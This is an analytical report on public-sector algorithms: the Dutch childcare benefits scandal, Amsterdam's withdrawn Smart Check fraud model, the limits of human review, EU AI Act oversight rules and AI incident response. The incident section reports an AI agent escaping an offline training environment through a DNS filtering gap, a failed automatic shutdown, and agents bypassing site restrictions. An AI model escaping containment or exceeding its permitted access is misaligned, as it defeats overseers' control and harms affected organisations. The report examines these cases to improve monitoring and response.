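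According to government answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), about 60% of recognised victims received exactly €30,000 after a full assessment of their case, so the assessment didn't increase the payment for most parents. The average payment was about €40,400, and the total was more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, which implies roughly 42,000 parents. Officials finished nearly all the assessments that December, almost five years after the resignation.

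Parents can also claim for further damage, such as illness caused by the affair, but these claims are moving slowly. The government wanted to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, handles most of the cases. In September 2026 it was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

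By October the government expected to miss its target. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million and that some parents were already demanding penalty payments for missed deadlines. Thousands of objections were still open, and the budget for the whole recovery operation was heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

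The bill could rise further because a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children, in a judgment published on 25 November 2026. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling a week later in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

### Trust among the people affected

Parents' choice of who handles their claims for further damage also gives some evidence of trust. They can tell their story to the foundation, which then works out an amount, or list their losses themselves on the finance ministry's website. Both routes follow the same principles. The ministry can make an offer within a month. The foundation takes three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions, but four out of five parents choose it.

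If parents distrusted the ministry, one would expect them to choose the foundation, and unlike answering a poll, that choice sets them back months. However, the foundation also offers a conversation with a person. After years of being asked for documents, some parents may prefer that to another form, even if they think the ministry would treat them fairly. If the ministry offered the same conversation and most parents still went to the foundation, distrust would be the likelier explanation.

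National opinion polls can't isolate the scandal's effect, for much the same reasons as with Robodebt. The roughly 42,000 parents recognised as victims are only about 0.3% of Dutch adults, and the cabinet resigned during the pandemic.

Many people on benefits distrusted the state long before the risk model. In 1984 a welfare office cut off a single mother, Albine Grumböck, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court. Marc van Hoof, a lawyer who has represented welfare recipients for decades, told reporters, "The government doesn't trust its people, and the people don't trust the government." If a survey found low trust among benefit recipients today, researchers would need a much older baseline to tell how much the childcare scandal had added to the distrust.

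### The algorithm register

The government opened its algorithm register in early 2022, partly in response to a motion in parliament. Anyone can look up what a listed algorithm does, what data it uses and whether the organisation has assessed its risks.

The Algorithm Register held 675 entries at the start of 2025 and 1,000 by that September, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed about 1,450 entries from 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026. Those entries included 41 high-risk AI systems and 653 "impactful" algorithms.

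Those numbers don't show how complete the register is, because nobody knows how many algorithms the Dutch government uses. The national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) inventoried AI at 70 government organisations for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. Senators later cited the report as finding that only 5% of high-risk systems were in the register. Coverage has probably improved since but is still uneven. Amsterdam had 69 entries in June 2026, while Maastricht and Zwolle had joined without publishing any and Gouda hadn't joined.

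Registration isn't a legal duty, and in September 2025 the state secretary for the interior decided not to make it one for the time being. The state secretary also asked the government's internal auditors to check the quality and completeness of the entries. The finance ministry planned for the benefits agency to publish its algorithms in 2026, four years after the register opened.

An entry can also mislead. The Algorithm Register's page on Amsterdam's fraud model, *Researchworthiness*, correctly lists the model as out of use. But it still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and fairer to almost every group. The city wrote that before a pilot in which the model was neither. It last edited the page in September 2025, almost two years after announcing the end of the project.

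Journalists did more than the register to expose faulty systems. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes report in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam discontinued its welfare-fraud model in 2023 after Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found racial and gender biases in it. The same newsroom requested Amsterdam's files in January 2023, before the city had registered its model. Reporters and auditors can use a register to find out which systems to ask about, but they still need the code and the results.

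### A supervisor and five conditions

Since 2023 a department of the Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms. In October 2024 the authority set out five conditions under which agencies may use software to choose files for checking without a specific law. Researchers then interviewed public agencies about these conditions. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), a letter to parliament from the interior ministry, presents their findings. The table combines the two conditions on discrimination.

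| Condition | Childcare risk model | Agencies interviewed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for discrimination before use and regularly afterwards | The tax administration did not assess the effects on human rights first | Some test, but not as a matter of routine |
| Legal consequences follow only after meaningful human review | Reviewers didn't know why a score was high | Agencies reported that an employee always assesses the file first |
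| Selection has no other serious effects | Payments stopped on selection | Agencies reported that they don't keep or share the results |
| People learn about the selection if a decision follows | Parents often got no explanation | Decisions didn't mention it, though some agencies were working on this |

The tax administration would have failed every condition, so the authority seems to have chosen them well. Agencies appear to have ended the worst practice, stopping a family's income on the basis of a score alone. But this evidence comes from the agencies themselves, and the sample wasn't representative. Some were still working out which of their tools counted as risk selection, according to NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), a response from the agencies' own network.

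Progress on discrimination has been slow. In its earlier audit *Algoritmes getoetst*, the Algemene Rekenkamer (the audit office) had already recommended constant checks for bias during design and use. One obstacle is that agencies may need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, but they aren't sure that privacy law lets them use such data for testing. The ministry is looking into this and helping to develop a standard test.

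The ministry writes in its letter that supervisors have acted on complaints several times in recent years, but it gives no examples. The data protection authority is also partway through a multi-year programme to supervise the tax administration, including its risk-selection tools. This is the most direct check so far on the organisation at the centre of the scandal, and the programme's findings will be better evidence than the number of register entries.

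The agencies and the ministry both want to keep risk selection. NPD maintains that effective public services need it and opposes extra rules for now. The agencies have an obvious interest in keeping their tools, but their reason is plausible because they receive far more files than staff can check.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using documents and data that the city released. Caseworkers screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted software to do the first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

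Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had claimed before. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted outside experts.

The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, and removed some variables at its request. But in March 2022 the council called for the project to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

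Some arithmetic supports the council. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Of the 121 applications it flags, 97 are not fraudulent. But caseworkers have the same difficulty when fraud is rare, and the city was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the original model's results.

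| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share flagged wrongly | 14% | 18% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing wrong | 26% | 44% |

By most of these measures, the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. If real problems are more common in one group's applications, no adjustment can make all these measures equal at once. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

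It did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases involving applicants with a non-Western nationality counted for less if the application had a real problem and for more if it didn't. The weights for Western nationalities changed in the opposite direction. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

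In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in a pilot of about three months. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people. A cut-off suited to the training cases was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the excess of flags. The city could have raised the cut-off.

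The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of applicants, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same gap.

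### Whether Amsterdam was right to stop

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a model with enormous bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, instead reports that the pilot did well on its chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. The journalists' version is more convincing because it includes results for each group of applicants. But the city ran those calculations on its own computers to protect applicants' privacy, and couldn't reproduce some of its earlier figures exactly.

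On this evidence, the city was justified in withdrawing Smart Check. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, which would have been reason enough to stop even without the bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city could have allowed this without risk to applicants by returning to its earlier method, in which staff checked the model's choices but took no action against anyone.

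Officials instead gave up on using AI to evaluate applicants. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said, "We're not going to do that anymore." The decision went further than the pilot's results justified, since one model's failure doesn't prove that every later one would fail. But it was far from a rejection of all algorithms, which the city still uses for other work.

De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have approved, because its members feared another scandal. If so, distrust had spread from one system to another, as in the transference experiments. But the council had seen the plans and objected specifically to the variables and to scoring everyone. It had also called the existing process discriminatory, so it wasn't simply holding the software to a higher standard.

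After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers. The city's tests had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

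## Whether adding a human reviewer restores control

Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose biases it had already measured. A common alternative after a failure is to keep the software and promise that a person will check its decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight described in them.

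The argument for human review goes roughly like this:

1. The reviewer notices when the system has made an error.
2. The reviewer has the information and time to judge the case.
3. The reviewer may overrule the system.
4. The reviewer overrules it more often when it is wrong than when it is right.
5. Adding the reviewer therefore reduces errors and gives people control over the system.

Any of the first four steps can fail. Even if all four succeed, the reviewer can add more errors than they remove.

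### Noticing errors

People tend to check a case less carefully when a system has already given an answer, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It can lead a caseworker to overlook a problem because the software raised no alert, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. According to Green, training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. He cites a study of police in London, who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

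Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested how well experts notice an AI system's errors by planting some. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten measures, such as factual accuracy. They then saw the AI's 120 scores, 34 of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong. The researchers excluded eight of the changed scores as invalid tests. The experts rejected the other 26 planted scores 44% of the time and the AI's correct scores 10% of the time. Even when a planted score was off by four points, they rejected it only 55% of the time.

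Reviewers miss some errors because they lack the knowledge to catch them. One biology video included the claim that cells copy their DNA during division, when they actually copy it beforehand. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, but the AI flagged the mistake.

The experts had scored every video before seeing the AI's scores, which seems to have protected them. After seeing a planted error, they revised only 21% of their scores, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the false score. Green also mentions experiments in which people used an algorithm better if they made a preliminary decision first. An agency could ask its reviewers to do the same, though the software would then save them little work.

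### Information and time

Reviewers don't always benefit from seeing more of the system's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes fact-checking experiments that compared several kinds of AI help. The kinds people relied on most made them more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. Showing only the evidence the AI had found worked better. In cases where the AI had little confidence, this raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on those it had judged correctly and did no measurable harm on those it had judged incorrectly (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

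Checking an AI agent is harder because it carries out a task in many steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read through a long list of an agent's steps missed small errors with serious effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. Reviewers' confidence alone would therefore be a poor measure of whether an agency's oversight had improved.

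A reviewer who checks 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Some systems leave far less time. In the 2018 Uber crash, the test car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before hitting the pedestrian, according to The Parliament Magazine. The car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes, long enough for the driver's attention to drift.

### Permission to overrule

Reviewers with formal authority may be unable to use it, or may not think to. Pilots of the 737 MAX could in principle stop MCAS, and Australian officials didn't use the discretion parliament had given them over job seekers' payments. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns against assuming that operators have the authority to decide and the means to override the system.

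Managers can also discourage overrides without forbidding them. If they judge reviewers by the number of cases closed, a reviewer who stops to investigate will look slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling reviewers that they may override, training them on cases known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding doesn't harm their careers.

### Telling good advice from bad

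Professionals don't necessarily follow a system less when they know it discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In summer 2023, each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

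Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Despite these overrides, the generic AI still influenced their decisions. Participants who used it favoured men, while people deciding alone had favoured women.

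Participants in the experiment earned only a few euros and got no feedback on their earlier choices, so it may understate what experienced reviewers can learn. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a European Commission summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clearer guidance on when to override the system.

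Results from courts are mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk assessment's recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the assessment. The review also cites evidence that some judges do better than the algorithm. A court would benefit from letting those judges overrule it, but would first have to identify them.

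*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms, which linked more frequent exceptions by managers to worse hires. Managers with weaker applicants may have had to make more exceptions, so the exceptions may not have caused the worse hires.

### How a selective reviewer can add errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the 50, but also reverses 38 of the 950 correct ones. The argument for review depends on reviewers overruling wrong decisions more often than correct ones, and this reviewer does, overruling 40% of the wrong decisions and 4% of the correct ones. Yet the number of errors rises from 50 to 68 (50 − 20 + 38).

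Adding the reviewer increases errors because the system makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. To reduce errors, the reviewer would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a correct one, but is only ten times as likely. The same reviewer would reduce errors if the system made fewer than ten correct decisions for every wrong one.

| Of 1,000 decisions | System gets 50 wrong | System gets 300 wrong |
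|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 20 | 120 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 38 | 28 |
| Errors after review | 68 | 208 |

If a reviewer overrules a share c of wrong decisions and a share w of correct ones, review reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above w / (c + w). For a reviewer who overrules 40% of wrong decisions and 4% of correct ones, this threshold is 0.04 / 0.44, or about 9%. For the experts in the study by Dong and colleagues, it would have been about 19% if they had reversed every score they disagreed with.

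Human review is therefore most likely to help when the automated system is bad, but in those cases there may be better remedies. Robodebt's debts calculated from averaged income were wrong so often that even a mediocre reviewer could have removed many false ones, but never using averages as proof of a debt would have prevented them all.

Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. A false debt can leave a family unable to pay the rent, while a missed overpayment costs the state some money. In the example, review would still be worthwhile if each error it corrected did more than 1.9 times as much harm as each one it introduced (38 ÷ 20).

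### Face matching, where review helped

In a face recognition experiment, reviewers caught most of the errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 people without special training to compare 12 pairs of faces each. Nine pairs showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm could mistake for the same person, depending on its security setting. The other three showed the same person twice.

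The volunteers caught over 90% of the false matches from the lowest security range and about 79% of those from the highest. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, but the mismatched pairs that remain look more alike. At the highest range, the volunteers also caught a much larger share of some algorithms' false matches than of others', although the four algorithms were about equally accurate. An agency that plans to use reviewers could consider this difference when choosing an algorithm.

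The volunteers also failed to confirm a third of the true matches. The researchers had picked difficult pairs, so people would probably do better with ordinary ones. Because three-quarters of the pairs were false, volunteers may have become too ready to answer "different". At a border, failing to confirm a true match might delay a traveller for a few minutes with an officer, while accepting a false one could let in an impostor, so review could be worth the inconvenience.

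Nobody told these reviewers what the algorithm had decided, an advantage that many reviewers don't have. They were also doing something that people do every day. Neither is usually true of a caseworker checking a fraud score.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green sorts the 41 policies into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can easily get round such a rule by having someone approve every output. Fourteen emphasise that officials may use their discretion, although most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people make decisions worse when they override algorithms. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term precisely.

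Some official guidance treats frequent overrides as a sign that human review is meaningful. Judging review this way could make decisions worse. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers overrule it 10% of the time, at least half of their overrides reverse correct decisions.

Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because the score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it needs to be accurate and fair. Relying on judges' discretion let the court approve the program without resolving its doubts about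 accuracy or fairness.

He is also concerned about who gets blamed. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies had far more say than the detective over whether the police used it.

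These examples are persuasive about what can happen but don't establish how often it does. Green didn't compare the systems agencies adopt under oversight rules with those they adopt without such rules. He also mentions that staff using a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

Green would instead require an agency to justify a system before using it, in a written report explaining why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and showing that it is accurate and fair. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, and be wary of software wherever decisions depend heavily on individual circumstances. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would have to show in experiments that they improve decisions, preferably testing lay people first and then the staff who would do the job. It would also need a plan to monitor overrides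 after adopting the system.

The agency would then publish the report, and could use the system only after the public or an elected body had approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

Amsterdam came close to the first part of this when it tested Smart Check on real applications and then withdrew it. But an agency that wants a system has a reason to write a favourable report, so whoever approves the system would need independent access to the evidence.

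### Stopping, appealing, auditing and approving

A reviewer who checks decisions one by one is only one form of human control.

| Form of control | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The decision at hand | May introduce more errors than it removes |
| Authority to stop the system | A fault that affects many decisions | Someone has to recognise the fault, and useful work stops too |
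| Appeal with reasons | A decision that the affected person knows is wrong | Many people don't appeal |
| Sampling audit | A pattern of errors, including in cases nobody questioned | Most individual errors remain until the agency acts |
| Approval before deployment | An unsuitable system, before it harms anyone | Later changes can introduce new faults |

The same reviewer can be more effective when reviewing only appealed decisions. Suppose 30 of the 50 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 60 of the 950 with correct ones. A third of the appealed decisions are then wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions. At the same 40% and 4% rates as before, the reviewer would correct 12 errors and introduce two or three, so the total number of errors would fall from 50 to about 40.

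Giving people reasons helps because they can tell whether a decision is wrong only if they know what it was based on. If a woman sees that the software assigned her A$1,000 of income in a fortnight when she had no job, she knows what to dispute. But as Green points out, appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. And few people will appeal against a mistake in their favour.

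An auditor who checked 200 of the 1,000 decisions at random would expect to find about 10 of the 50 errors. That corrects few cases, but it estimates the error rate to within about three percentage points and may reveal a cause that the errors share. A random sample also includes cases that the software does not flag as problems.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows the value of checking cases the AI doesn't flag, using a simulation of US food benefits. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review raised the number to 25. Ordinary review still helped when the AI flagged every error it could detect, raising the number from 21 to 27, because the AI couldn't detect some types of error at all.

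Authority to stop the system is most useful to someone who sees these audits and appeals together, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time may never learn that the same fault affects thousands of people. Whoever has that authority also needs another way to provide the service, or they may hesitate to stop a system they know is faulty.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in recruitment, lending and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, the people responsible for oversight must be able, as appropriate, to:

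- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

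When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues missed 21% of false matches at the highest security range. If two reviewers performed like these volunteers and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 4% of false matches, but both would confirm only 45% of the difficult true matches. Two people often find the same faces confusing, so a second reviewer would change both figures less than this. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate there, although a false match in these areas can be especially harmful.

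Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the regulation, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

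Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A welfare agency could therefore keep using an existing model for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applied to it.

Much will depend on what "effectively" means in Article 14. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that the article could protect people better than the EU's data protection rule against solely automated decisions, because it requires more than a person's presence. The overseer doesn't have to take part in every decision but must be able to intervene. The paper also acknowledges that a threshold for effective oversight is hard to set.

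Checking that the controls exist would not show that a human reviewer restores control. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the system keeps records of its actions. These checks are sensible, but the reviewer who raised errors from 50 to 68 could pass them. Awareness of automation bias is not enough either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for not adequately addressing the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

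A better test would measure people's decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people working alone with people who see the AI's prediction, with and without its reasons. Testers would record how long people take, how many errors they correct and how serious the errors are. They should also test the AI working alone, because otherwise they can't tell whether adding a reviewer makes the AI's decisions worse.

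*Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how readily people accept advice by counting only cases in which they initially disagreed with the AI. Otherwise, someone who had already reached the same answer would seem to be relying on the AI.

All these tests require knowing the right answer, a difficulty that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises. Testers can check a welfare debt against payslips, but an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so testing reviewers in recruitment will be harder.

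### Trust in an untested reviewer

People are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a person is involved in the decision, according to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025). In the transference experiments, promising that an official would make the final decision stopped distrust from spreading from one algorithm to another.

An agency could therefore regain the public's trust by announcing the reviewer from the worked example, even though it would then make 18 more mistakes in every thousand decisions.

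The announcement could also weaken other controls. People who think an official has already checked their case may see little point in appealing. If 15 of the 50 people with wrong decisions appealed instead of 30, the appeals reviewer would correct 6 errors instead of 12. Politicians might feel less need for an audit. If another failure followed, the agency could blame the reviewer, as the police chief in Detroit blamed the investigation.

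*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one part of managing risk and says that its effectiveness needs evaluating. Before promising human review, an agency could test reviewers on cases whose correct answers it already knows, then publish how many errors the reviewers caught and how many correct decisions they reversed.

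## Responding to AI incidents

Some reviewers and stop buttons will fail however well an operator tests them, and the operator then has to respond before it knows all the facts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had to do this in September 2026, when one of its unreleased AI agents reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. The company paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

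A full response has nine steps, some of which overlap.

| Step | For safety | For trust |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | Shortens the time in which harm can grow | Lets the operator report it before somebody else does |
| Stop or limit the system | Prevents further harm | Gives evidence that people can control it |
| Preserve records | Helps engineers find the cause | Lets outsiders check the operator's account |
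| Notify | Lets affected people protect themselves | Makes concealment less likely |
| Name systems with the same defect | Directs repairs to them | Tells people which other systems to doubt |
| Compensate | Limits lasting harm | Makes good a loss, which an apology can't |
| Investigate independently | Can find causes that the operator missed | Provides findings from people with less to gain |
| Set conditions for return | Keeps an unrepaired system out of use | Gives people a promise they can check |
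| Monitor afterwards | Catches repairs that didn't work | Builds a new record of performance |

### Detecting and stopping

The OpenAI agent was training on a search task, using a stored copy of the web. It first tried to contact a search engine directly and failed, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address directory, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

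Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

OpenAI had assumed that the agent couldn't reach the internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to a company statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but this helped little without a working way to stop the agent.

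OpenAI already had a rule for serious alerts, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Staff were supposed to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the rule covered this alert, they were about two hours late to pause.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞 on OpenAI's new safety measures, says the company has since built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to include a stop function. If the Control Room breaks down, the most capable research models also stop.

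With the Control Room, an order given as soon as the person saw the alert would have ended the September run after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of that time would have passed before anyone noticed the problem, so only faster detection could shorten it much further.

More sensitive detection means more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day, ten of which are real escapes. If it catches all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, about 100 of its 110 alerts are false. A laboratory can tolerate pausing 100 harmless runs for half an hour, but a welfare agency that held up 100 correct payments would need a quick way to release them.

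A halt is also a public sign that something has gone wrong. An operator worried about its reputation might therefore wait longer for certainty than is safe, which is a good reason to set the time limit beforehand.

### Preserving records

Repairing a faulty system immediately can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a supplier of a high-risk system may not alter it in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes before telling the authorities. The guidance's examples include overwriting training data, editing log files and disabling monitoring tools.

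It is hard to justify delaying a repair while a fault is still hurting people. The operator can usually stop the harm and preserve the evidence by switching the system off, copying its software, settings and logs, and then working on the copy. When people depend on the system every hour, the operator may have to repair it first and record each change.

OpenAI decided not to resume the run in which the agent escaped, and planned to start a new one with more measures to constrain the model's behaviour. This is sensible for safety, because training had already penalised this kind of escape and the agent did it anyway. However, the abandoned run is the most useful one to preserve for investigators.

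### Notifying the people affected

In September 2026 OpenAI set deadlines for disclosing its models' misbehaviour. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases involving other organisations can take longer, and legal or security duties can delay the details.

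The company met the shorter deadline for the 20 September escape, which it reported on the 25th. Earlier disclosures were much slower. One of the six incidents it published when announcing the policy dated from the previous October. Australian authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics site in June. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

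Organisations affected by an AI incident may have no way of finding out unless the developer tells them. 北京商报 reports that two companies whose systems were affected by escaped agents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

Early notices are more likely to contain mistakes, and correcting them can make it look as if the operator lied. The Commission's guidance deals with this by allowing an incomplete first report. The operator should say plainly what it doesn't yet know. Cruise's first public account was incomplete in a much worse way, because it left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

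Publishing full details before the gap is fixed can also be dangerous, since it may show attackers how to exploit it. A reasonable order is to give the technical details privately to regulators and the affected organisations, tell the public what happened and who may have been harmed, and publish the rest once the gap is fixed.

### Reporting laws in December 2026

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities, but only California's reporting requirement is in force.

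| | Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power | Large developers of frontier models |
| To whom | National authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York state |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Broadly the same as SB 53 |
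| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Start | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The European duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the amendment that postponed the rules on human oversight also postponed this duty to the same dates, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

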